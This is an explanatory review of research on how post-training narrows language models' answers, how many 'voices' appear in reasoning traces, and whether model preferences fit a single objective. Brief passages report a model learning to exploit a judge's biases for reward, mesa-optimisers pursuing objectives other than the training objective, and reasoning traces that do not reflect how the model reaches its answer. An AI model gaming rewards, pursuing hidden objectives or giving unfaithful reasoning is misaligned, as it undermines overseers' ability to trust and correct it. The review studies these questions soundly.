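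Within each run, they could describe the relationship with a simple equation,

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is the score on test problems, H is the policy entropy, and a and b are numbers fitted to the run. Since exp(H) is roughly the effective number of tokens the model chooses between, the score rises in a straight line as that number falls towards 1. When entropy is exhausted, exp(H) is 1 and the score reaches its ceiling of b − a. With invented values of a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, a model with an entropy of 0.5 scores 0.24, and its ceiling is 0.5.

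Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of training for the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict the next 200. For the final score, the typical error was 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. This is impressive, although the curve only converts an entropy into a score. The ceiling can be calculated from a and b alone, but predicting the score at a particular later step also requires the entropy at that step.

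The close fit doesn't show that falling entropy causes the gain or sets the limit, and the researchers' own experiments suggest a looser connection. Adding a reward for entropy kept it stable but did not improve the scores, and a KL penalty kept it stable but lowered them. They then restricted the updates on the small share of tokens that reduced entropy most, which are mostly tokens that were already likely and that led to above-average rewards. With one version, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as in ordinary training, and the 32-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics tests rose from 45.8 to 52.2. This higher score shows that the original run's limit came from the training method rather than the model.

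Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the law may not be universal, since other groups saw different patterns with other models or with training data the model had not generated. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) challenges the idea that models trade entropy for performance. Its method rewards the model for low entropy, without using correct answers. If entropy were only a reserve for exploration, deliberately using it up should not improve reasoning.

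Average entropy is hard to interpret partly because entropy is concentrated at certain tokens. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds that it is higher at words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however", and when a model checks or corrects itself. A fall in the average over all tokens could mean that the model no longer considers alternatives, or only that its grammar has become more predictable.

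Answers can also vary a lot even when the average entropy per token is low, because small uncertainties add up over a long answer. At an entropy of 0.01 per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a total entropy of 10, which corresponds to about 22,000 equally likely answers, though they might differ only in trivial wording. Still, very low entropy can be a warning sign. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that a more severe collapse in entropy is associated with poorer calibration, meaning that the model's confidence is a less reliable guide to whether it is right.

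### Wording, strategies and solutions

Even measures based on meaning can miss the variety that matters in mathematics, which is variety in how problems are solved. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, asked people whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. Two solutions counted as different if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint, for example coordinates instead of classical geometry. Two annotators judged each of 80 pairs and agreed on 80 per cent of them.

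Standard measures often contradicted these judgements. Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text, such as the restated conditions and the final answer, which makes different approaches look alike. But rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0 makes a single approach look like two different ones. When the researchers paraphrased solutions, pairs with the same approach often ended up further apart than pairs with different approaches.

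To test more solutions, Lee and colleagues had a language model sort them by approach. Its labels matched the human labels 85 per cent of the time. They found that existing measures could usually distinguish a set with one approach from a set with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two from three.

This weakness matters because some training methods reward variety directly. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 16 correct solutions contained an average of 1.96 distinct approaches before training and 1.76 after ordinary RLVR. Three methods that rewarded differences in embeddings, text or equations preserved the differences they rewarded, but ended with only 1.51 to 1.57 approaches. In a smaller model, two of the three kept slightly more approaches than ordinary RLVR, but all three ended with fewer than the starting model.

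After ordinary RLVR, the larger model used fewer approaches but solved more problems, with pass@32 rising from 66.5 to 71.7 per cent. When Lee and colleagues used extra computation to choose among candidate solutions, the gains were larger for sets that contained several approaches. But rewarding the model whenever the judge detected different approaches did not work, because the model learned to exploit the judge's biases.

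d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid the need for a judge. Their benchmark, ModeBench, contains problems with many correct solutions, and a program identifies which solution each answer contains. One task is to colour the points of a network so that connected points never share a colour. In the colouring task, the modes are different valid answers. In the algebra task, they are different routes to the same answer.

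Their measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different modes. If the shares of the modes among correct answers are q₁, q₂ and so on, it equals

1 − Σ qᵢ².

An even split between two modes gives a score of 0.5, and a 90-to-10 split gives 0.18. Wrong answers don't count, so a model cannot lower its score just by making fewer mistakes.

After RLVR training, a model with 3 billion parameters gave less varied answers in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered five kinds of task and three RLVR algorithms. On the Python task, it solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with one of the algorithms.

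Seven leading models from several developers also gave answers concentrated on a few solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight correct answers to each of 128 colouring problems, but those eight included only 1.16 different colourings on average. Asking more often helped little, and 500 attempts at the Python task found fewer than 2 per cent of the known solutions. These results describe finished models, so they do not show which stage of training made the answers less varied.

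d'Aliberti and colleagues then stored one example of every correct solution the model had found during training, and had it practise all of them equally. Both accuracy and variety improved, in models of three sizes. Losing variety is therefore not a necessary price of accuracy in these tasks. The result also supports the explanation from Sinha and colleagues, since the method works by breaking the link between how often a solution appears and how much training reinforces it.

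### How varied the answers ought to be

A low score is only a problem if the answers should have been more varied. Every sampled answer to "What is 7 × 8?", for example, should be 56. Skobelev and colleagues therefore compare a model with a target, such as the distribution of people's answers to a survey question. They calculate the chance that two independent answers from the model match, and divide it by the same chance for the target.

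Suppose people split evenly between two options, so two people agree half the time. If a model picks the first option 90 per cent of the time, two of its answers match with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. Dividing the model's rate by the people's rate gives a ratio of 1.64, and any ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than its target. Now suppose 70 per cent of people choose one of four options and 10 per cent choose each of the others. Two people then agree 52 per cent of the time. If a model picks all four equally often, two of its answers match 25 per cent of the time, so the ratio is 0.48 and the model is too varied.

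Models can be either too uniform or too varied compared with people. Skobelev and colleagues tested four models on three large surveys and found that three were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they compared the models' answers with people's accepted solutions, the typical ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than people. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, the ratios moved close to 1 on the surveys and towards 1 on the programming problems, whether they had started above or below it.

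The ratio measures only how varied the answers are, so a ratio of 1 does not guarantee that they are right. If 90 per cent of people say yes and 90 per cent of the model's answers are no, the ratio is still 1.

These results seem to conflict with *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026), which found that more SFT examples made a model's answers less varied. The likely explanation is that SFT copies the variety of its data. Skobelev and colleagues trained on answers from many people, while the examples that Springer and colleagues used were less varied than the model's pretraining text. The rise and fall of variety along Olmo 3's Instruct route also fits this explanation.

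### An image generator that improved as it narrowed

In *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy*, Koddenbrock, Rapp and colleagues (2026) tracked how varied a model's images were across many checkpoints of the same training run. They trained the model to generate microscope images of microtubules, thin filaments inside cells. Each image starts from a mask, an outline showing where the filaments should be, and the model fills in a realistic texture. Researchers can use such images to train software that traces filaments.

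A common quality score for generated images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images; lower is better. The final checkpoint had the best score on a version of FID adapted to microscopy, 0.07 against 0.14 for a checkpoint from the middle of training. But its images had become too alike, with a nearly uniform texture. Their average similarity to one another was 0.93, compared with 0.89 for the middle checkpoint and 0.88 for real images.

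In all eight training configurations the researchers tried, variety first improved during training and then collapsed. Similarity to real images hardly changed, so measuring it would not have revealed the problem either. The researchers' own measure tracked the Vendi score almost exactly.

Koddenbrock and colleagues chose the middle checkpoint with a score that combines realism, variety and colour. Eleven experts could not distinguish its images from real ones, and tracing software trained only on these images did about as well on real recordings as software trained on real images. Koddenbrock and colleagues later discovered that their reference images included some from the training set. After they corrected this, the chosen checkpoint ranked second out of 200.

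This case shows why a developer should log variety separately and compare it with a reference. Here the reference was the real images, and without them nobody could have judged whether a similarity of 0.93 was too high.

### Whether narrow answers mean a narrow interior

A model that always gives the same kind of answer might have lost the ability to give other kinds, or it might still give them on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) therefore distinguishes default collapse, in which a model favours one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify one, from in-context steerability, the model's ability to adopt another perspective when prompted to.

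The researchers trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. The training questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each side. At each checkpoint, they tested the model without instructions and then told it to answer from each side in turn.

Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions well before the end of the first pass through the data. At first they could still take the other side when instructed to, but this ability declined as training went on. Measuring only the answers they gave without such instructions would have missed this later and more serious loss.

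The results also depended on the test's format. Some checkpoints that no longer picked the other side's option in a multiple-choice question could still argue for that side in a written answer. This ability also declined with more training.

Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models were refusing to take the other side or could no longer tell which answer belonged to it. In most cases where the models didn't take the other side, they also couldn't recognise the answer that matched it. Training them only to recognise which answer expressed which side restored much of their steerability, though they mostly still favoured the trained side by default. Much of what the models needed to take the other side may therefore have remained in them, but the extra training may have retaught some of it.

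Prompting alone recovers only part of the lost variety. Springer and colleagues had models of different sizes write stories and compared features such as the location, genre and main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. Asking an instruction-tuned model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one conversation, increased variety, but not to the base model's level. Karouzos and colleagues found that suppressing the written reasoning of Olmo 3's Think models did not restore variety either, and made the models less accurate.

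A model may still contain variety that no prompt can bring out. Springer and colleagues pretrained models on documents that each began with a short description of their topic and content. SFT then taught the models to write answers that fit such descriptions, without changing how they chose the descriptions. When the finished models wrote a description before answering, they lost only about a sixth as much variety as models trained with ordinary SFT. This suggests that ordinary SFT mainly changes which ideas a model selects and does not necessarily erase the others.

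Measurements of representations don't rise and fall with the variety of answers. Olmo 3's answers lost most of their variety during SFT or DPO. In the Tülu model that Li, Agrawal and colleagues studied, however, effective rank rose during both stages and fell only during RLVR. The comparison is rough because the models and inputs differ, but it doesn't support using one measurement as a substitute for the other.

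The experiments by Dierking and colleagues come closest to single-objective convergence, because a preference trained on some topics spread to others. The models favoured the trained side even in questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. But the researchers had deliberately trained this one value from one side, and a model could favour individualism everywhere without having a single objective that governs the rest of its behaviour.

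## How many perspectives appear in a model's reasoning

Post-training often makes a model's separate answers more alike, but it can increase the variety within each one. Reasoning models write out a long passage of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that these traces resemble a discussion between people who propose ideas, object and check each other's work, and that the discussion helps the model reach the right answer. They have good evidence that reinforcement learning can make traces more conversational, but much weaker evidence that the model itself contains several perspectives.

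### Counting voices with an AI judge

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which are ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours in each trace: asking a question and then answering it, shifting to another viewpoint or approach, setting viewpoints against each other, and reconciling them.

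The comparison adjusts for the problem and for the length of the trace, since any behaviour is more likely to appear in a longer text. The share of traces with repeated questions and answers was 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and the share with repeated shifts of perspective was 21 points higher. For QwQ-32B the differences were 46 and 38 points. The researchers report more frequent conflict between viewpoints only for QwQ-32B, which slightly weakens the case for a theory about debate. DeepSeek-R1's traces were more conversational on harder problems.

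The judge also counted the perspectives in each trace. It found roughly three in a typical trace from a reasoning model and one or two in a typical trace from the other models. When the task was to rewrite a single sentence, it found seven in DeepSeek-R1's trace and only one in DeepSeek-V3's. The seven included one that proposed alternatives and one that objected when a proposal changed the meaning.

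For each perspective, the judge filled in a short personality questionnaire and described the perspective's expertise. The diversity of a personality trait is the standard deviation of its ratings within a trace. For example, if two perspectives are rated 2 and 4 for agreeableness, the diversity of that trait is 1. To measure the diversity of expertise, the researchers turned the descriptions into vectors and calculated how far the vectors were from their average. Reasoning models' perspectives had more diverse expertise and personalities, except in conscientiousness, where they were more alike.

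### What the test on human debates can show

To validate the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with two to eight speakers, after removing the speakers' names and running the text together. The judge's count of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true number. It assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. Its estimates of the diversity of the speakers' expertise had a correlation of 0.55 with estimates from their biographies. This validation did not cover the personality ratings.

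A rank correlation only tests whether the judge puts the debates in the right order by number of speakers. A judge that always counted one speaker too many would still have a perfect correlation. Every debate also had at least two real speakers, so the test cannot show how often the judge finds several voices in one person's writing. The judge might well count two voices in an essay whose author raises an objection and then answers it, so essays like that would be a better test.

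Even a perfect judge would describe only the text, and a single process in a language model could produce several voices, just as one novelist can write a quarrel between five characters. Kim and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion.

### Two measures from inside a model

To study internal representations as well as text, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder on DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The autoencoder broke each representation from the model's fifteenth layer into a few of 32,768 features, each of which is a direction in the layer's representation space. People or language models describe a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active. From such descriptions, an AI classifier labelled 5,455 of the features as related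 to personality and 15,436 as related to expertise.

Coverage is the number of features in one of these categories that are active anywhere in a trace. Entropy measures how evenly the activity is spread across those features. If four features are each active on 10 tokens, entropy is higher than if they are active on 37, 1, 1 and 1 tokens, although coverage is 4 in both cases.

Neither measure counts perspectives. A feature adds to coverage if it is active on even one token, and nearly half of all the features belong to the expertise category. A lecturer who moved from physics to finance would activate many expertise features while speaking from a single perspective.

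Kim and colleagues fed the finished traces to another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded which of its features became active. DeepSeek-R1's traces had higher coverage and entropy than those of three instruction-tuned models. This result supports the judge's finding that the texts are more varied, but it doesn't directly measure activity inside DeepSeek-R1.

### Strengthening one conversational feature

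The researchers next tried to change the model's behaviour through a single feature. They chose one that is active on words such as "Oh!", which a language model had summarised as a marker of surprise, realisation or acknowledgement. About 66 per cent of the passages that activated it were conversational. They added the feature's direction d to the representation h at every token the model generated,

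h′ = h + s·d,

where s sets the strength. This is called steering.

The model then played Countdown, an arithmetic game that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 such problems, accuracy rose from 27.1 per cent without steering to 54.8 per cent at a steering strength of 10, and fell to 23.8 per cent at −10. All four conversational behaviours became more frequent with positive steering and less frequent with negative steering.

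Positive steering also activated about 316 more personality features and 391 more expertise features per trace, after adjustment for length. Entropy rose by 0.26 for personality features and 0.10 for expertise features. If the researchers used natural logarithms, these increases mean that the effective number of active features grew by about 30 per cent for personality and 10 per cent for expertise.

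Kim and colleagues tested whether any feature would have had the same effect by steering with 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones, each on 16 problems. On average, the conversational features improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points more than the non-conversational ones. The surprise feature improved it by almost 28 points, so most of that gain depends on something particular to the feature and not on conversation in general. The conversational features also had to be ones that tend to be active near the start of a sentence, while the others did not. Words that open sentences, such as "wait" or "but", may redirect an argument whether or not they sound conversational.

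### A second voice or a second look

Steering may have worked simply because it made the model check its work more often. With the surprise feature strengthened, traces contained on average 5.8 more checks of a result against the target, and the model also backtracked more. In a statistical model, checking and three related habits accounted for about a fifth of the gain in accuracy. The rest was classed as a direct effect of steering, but "direct" means only that those four habits did not account for it. The analysis did not test whether a wider range of perspectives explained the rest.

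d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, got a sizeable improvement from a second look alone. They had small models answer a problem, then asked again with an added sentence telling the model to reconsider and think step by step. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. The sentence was the same every time and introduced no new character or expertise.

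The features may also not represent what they seem to. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues tested features that are more active on reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary, non-reasoning passages. This noticeably activated between 45 and 90 per cent of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For a distilled DeepSeek model the same size as the one Kim and colleagues steered, the figure was 77 per cent on one dataset and 59 per cent on the other.

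A language model then tried to write passages that activated the remaining features without containing any reasoning, and to reword real reasoning so that the features no longer activated. None of the 248 features it tested qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Ma and colleagues did not test the surprise feature, and they note that reasoning could still be spread over many features.

Their results make the rise in coverage harder to interpret. One of the personality features that became more active under steering responds to informal expressions of confusion or frustration. If steering makes the model write "Oh" and "Wait" more often, those words alone may activate such features, even if no new personality is present. Steering with reasoning features also does not reliably improve a model. When Ma and colleagues strengthened three of these features one at a time in a different model,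 accuracy on two difficult benchmarks stayed the same or fell.

### Voices that appear during reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence comes from a training experiment, because it follows the same model over time. Kim and colleagues took Qwen-2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it on Countdown for 250 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward was

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format,

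where each term is 1 or 0 and the format term only requires the reasoning and the answer to be in the right places. Nothing in the reward favoured conversation. Every ten steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,024 new problems and had the judge count the conversational behaviours.

Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent. Questions followed by answers became more frequent first, then conflicts and shifts of perspective. In an example from step 40, the model worked through combinations mechanically. In one from step 120, the judge found two personas, and the text had begun to use "we". Reconciliation hardly increased, so the model seems to have learned to switch approaches more than to combine them.

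Shifts of perspective peaked at around step 160 and then became rarer. The researchers suggest the model could by then reach the answer with fewer shifts. They report no loss of accuracy from this decline, so an alert triggered by it would have been a false alarm.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on solutions to the same problems, written either as a dialogue between named characters or as a monologue, before starting reinforcement learning. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the model fine-tuned on dialogues was right 38 per cent of the time and the one fine-tuned on monologues 28 per cent. Their accuracies eventually converged. With Llama-3.2-3B, the dialogue version was still ahead at step 150, with 40 per cent accuracy compared with 18 per cent for the monologue version.

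However, the dialogues and monologues differed in more than the number of voices. In the example Kim and colleagues give, the characters make a failed attempt, notice that it misses the target and start again, while the monologue goes straight to the answer and verifies it. The dialogues may therefore have taught the model to recover from mistakes, which a single voice can also do. A fairer comparison would use monologues with as many failed attempts. Training on Countdown dialogues also helped a model learn to spot false political headlines, but it was compared with a model that had no such fine-tuning, so the benefit may not come from the dialogue form.

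Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro collected more than a million reasoning traces from checkpoints of models trained on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. Only about 6 per cent contained a change of strategy partway through, and these changes did not become more frequent with training. Traces with a change were usually less accurate. On mathematics, the smallest model was right in 14 per cent of traces with a change and 33 per cent of those without.

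The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Kim and colleagues counted any move to a different idea or approach, whereas d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted a change only when an explicit cue such as "wait" came with a real change of plan, and recorded no change when in doubt. Training also had much less effect in the second study, raising the smallest model's accuracy on mathematics from 31 to 35 per cent, so there was little new behaviour to observe. Finally, a model is more likely to change course when its first attempt is going badly, which would lower the accuracy of traces containing a change even if changing course helped.

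### How much of a trace the model uses

A discussion in the trace can help only if it affects the answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues studied this in the same version of DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning Theater* (2026). They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's final answer from its activations partway through a trace. They also used a separate language model to check whether the text in the same part of the trace gave an answer.

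On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recall, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start, well before the text revealed it. For a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe was more than 90 per cent confident from the beginning, yet the trace went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved together. The researchers' measure of mismatch between the two, which is near 0 when they improve at the same rate, was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions.

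Some of the back-and-forth seems to reflect real uncertainty. In traces where the probe stayed at least 90 per cent confident throughout, the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation in 2 of every 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the other traces. This fits the finding that DeepSeek-R1's traces are more conversational on hard problems, where the written reasoning is more likely to matter. But Boppana and colleagues found that changes in the probe's prediction did not consistently come before or after changes of mind in the text.

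Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested individual reasoning steps by slightly changing the numbers in them and measuring how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, since a step can look useless merely because earlier steps already contain the same information. The score is the average size of the two effects. If changing a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93 in the first case and from 0.40 to 0.10 in the second, the score is (0.02 + 0.30)/2, or 0.16.

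Many steps had almost no effect. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 30 per cent for the larger Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps were self-checks. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy. A count of perspectives gives these low-scoring steps the same weight as steps that determine the answer. However, the method is less informative about remarks such as "let's try another approach" because it works by changing numbers.

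Other researchers doubt that the meaning of a trace matters much. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones without reducing a model's performance on a formal reasoning task, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). *Beyond Semantics* (2025) concludes that traces can improve performance without having a meaning that users can rely on. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues warn that treating traces as human-like thought leads to questionable research. Assigning personalities to parts of a trace is clearly open to that criticism.

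The science questions in *Reasoning Theater* are evidence against the strongest version of this view, because the model's internal prediction improved along with its written reasoning. Researchers interviewed by Quanta Magazine also cautioned that results from small open models may not hold for the leading models. This would be difficult to check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw traces, so only the developers could count the perspectives in them.

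### Several voices under one reward

The Countdown experiment measured variety only within traces, which does not guarantee variety across answers. A model could generate the same argument between the same two perspectives for every problem, in which case sixteen traces would be no more varied than one. A developer who wants to know whether reinforcement learning has narrowed a model therefore needs to measure variety both within traces and across answers.

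The number of voices in a model's reasoning also does not show how many objectives the model has. The reward in that experiment was almost entirely for correct answers, and the two personas that the judge found at step 120 were both trying to reach the same target number. Arguing with itself might help a model achieve a single objective, and a model with several conflicting tendencies might still write in one calm voice.

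## Whether a model's preferences fit a single objective

A model's choices are better evidence of its objectives than the number of voices in its reasoning. If one objective governed everything a model did, its choices should be consistent with one another and its failures should follow a pattern. Tests of these two predictions seem to conflict. More capable models make choices that fit a single preference ranking more closely, but when models fail at long and difficult tasks, they tend to fail differently each time.

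### Two accounts of what training produces

An optimiser searches through possibilities for one that scores well on some objective. A training algorithm is an optimiser, since it searches for weights that reduce the error. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when the trained network would be an optimiser too. They call the training algorithm the base optimiser and a network that runs its own search a mesa-optimiser. Training optimises an ordinary image classifier to label pictures, but the classifier is not a mesa-optimiser because it does not search for anything when it labels one.

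A mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the training objective. Suppose every maze in training has a green exit. A network that searches for the exit will earn the same reward as one that searches for anything green, and the two will behave differently only when the exit is another colour. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-optimiser's objective match the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues leave open when training produces a mesa-optimiser. Single-objective convergence is a stronger claim, because it requires one mesa-optimiser to control all of the model's behaviour.

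According to *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme of the same name, reward strengthens whatever computations were active in a network shortly before it arrived. For example, a baby who gets a lollipop into its mouth becomes more likely to reach for a bright red disc the next time it sees one. A shard is a computation strengthened in this way, and it steers behaviour in the situations that activate it. Shards later combine into larger ones that respond to more situations and draw on more knowledge of the world. The evidence is thin, and according to the overview, the theory will probably not work out.

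A capable agent might not stay divided in this way. Conflict between shards harms the agent, as when someone alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars. An agent that could reflect on its own behaviour might notice the conflict and rely on a general planner, which would choose the best plan overall given what all the shards favour. The agent would then act much as if it had a single objective.

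*Shard Theory* accepts part of this argument. If shards negotiated perfectly, together they would nearly maximise a blend of their aims. But the blend would still contain a term for each shard, so the original aims would survive. Shards may also resist changes that threaten them. The overview's example is a student who turns down a place at a top law school for fear of becoming more selfish there. A policy that satisfies every shard in its own situations does not determine what the agent does in situations that no shard covers.

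A capable model can make consistent choices under either account, so we can't tell from consistency alone whether one aim has replaced the others or the model has settled into a stable compromise among many aims.

### Fitting a ranking to a model's choices

Suppose a model chooses between a kayak, a horse and ten dollars, two at a time. It picks the kayak over the horse, the horse over the money, and the kayak over the money. These choices are transitive. If we assign 3 to the kayak, 2 to the horse and 1 to the money, the model always picks the option with the higher number. An assignment of numbers like this is called a utility function.

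If the model picked the money over the kayak instead, its choices would form a cycle. No utility function could describe them, because it would have to assign the kayak both a higher and a lower number than the money. Two of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choices among three outcomes are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce one a quarter of the time.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave such choices to 23 chat models. Their 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty. Each question described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. There were 124,750 possible pairs, so they concentrated on those whose ranking was still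 uncertain.

They then fitted a utility model that allows for noise. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x and y have average utilities of 1.0 and 0.2 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose x with probability Φ(0.8), or 79 per cent of the time.

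Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisive each model was, how often its choices formed cycles, and how well the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit. All three improved with the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a cycle. Simple classifiers also predicted the choices from the models' activations, with higher accuracy in larger models.

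More capable models also passed other tests. The utility they assigned to a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that capable models answer such questions consistently, but they could do so without having a single aim. A model that knows the populations of American cities can rank them without cycles, but this doesn't show that it is trying to make cities larger. Similarly, a model might rank outcomes by how desirable people generally consider them. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and they suspect overlapping pretraining data is the reason.

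The trend also comes from comparing finished models, so it does not show whether any one model's preferences became more coherent as it trained. Larger models may be more consistent because they understand the questions better.

### Order and wording

Some models tend to answer "A" whichever outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. If it answers "A" whichever outcome is listed first, each outcome is chosen half the time, as it should be if the two have equal utility. The researchers found that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices. But averaging would hide a weak preference if the bias towards "A" were strong enough to override it.

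Position bias can also exaggerate the link between capability and fewer cycles. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. When the models chose between questions to answer, the more capable ones produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Leaving out the six models with the strongest position bias weakened this slightly, to −0.60. When they chose between professional tasks, the correlation among models without strong position bias was only −0.25, which is not statistically significant. The researchers prefer the unfiltered results, because a model whose choices depend on position is incoherent whatever the cause.

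*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that models' choices between investment portfolios were highly transitive, but that the same models often gave different weights to identical portfolios when the labels or positions changed.

Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels of the questions they gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They also placed the questions inside long records of software work. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated. But uniform rescaling doesn't affect correlation, so it would still be perfect if a new wording halved every difference in utility.

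Larger changes of wording can matter much more. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports results from 82 models given two logically equivalent descriptions of a voting dilemma in which individual and group interests conflict. The models chose the same option 4.3 per cent of the time under one description and 68.8 per cent under the other. Stable utilities under small changes of phrasing therefore don't show that a model has one ranking for every context.

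The distances between outcomes are less certain than their order. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated this rate by fitting the curve U = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people from each country. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is exp((b₂ − b₁)/a). With a = 0.5, increasing the gap between the two values of b from 1.15 to 1.45 raises the rate from 10 to 18, so a modest shift in the fitted utilities can change the rate a great deal. The question also asked which state of the world the model preferred, not whom it would save.

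In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a described person would pay for various items. If someone would pay 30 dollars for a lamp and 20 for a chair, they should pay 10 to exchange the chair for the lamp. The models' answers did not fit any single utility function. The models were judging another person's preferences, but their answers show that a model can rank items consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another.

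### Whether preferred outcomes motivate a model

A ranking matters more for safety if it guides what the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the utility measurements on seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.

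Judges who could not see the prize preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better when explicitly urged to make an effort, and entries written that way won 76.8 per cent of the time. The prize could also matter, since entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no stated prize.

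Zhou and Ackerman found that offering a prize brought no improvement over offering none, even though both prizes were usually good, such as saving the lives of people from one country or another, and would seem to give a model reason to try hard for either. This is strong evidence that these utilities don't work as general motives, although a model might still act on them where its choice directly determines the outcome.

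The experiment by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues comes closer to that situation, because the models had to do what they chose. They picked the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answers the asker would not welcome. These tendencies affect behaviour, but a model can have several stable tendencies without having a single objective.

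### One noisy ranking or several

Inconsistent choices might come from one ranking with noise, or from several rankings that are each consistent. Suppose a model picks one of three rankings at random for each question. From best to worst, they are ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the model makes each of these choices two-thirds of the time. Its most frequent choices form a cycle even though every ranking is transitive.

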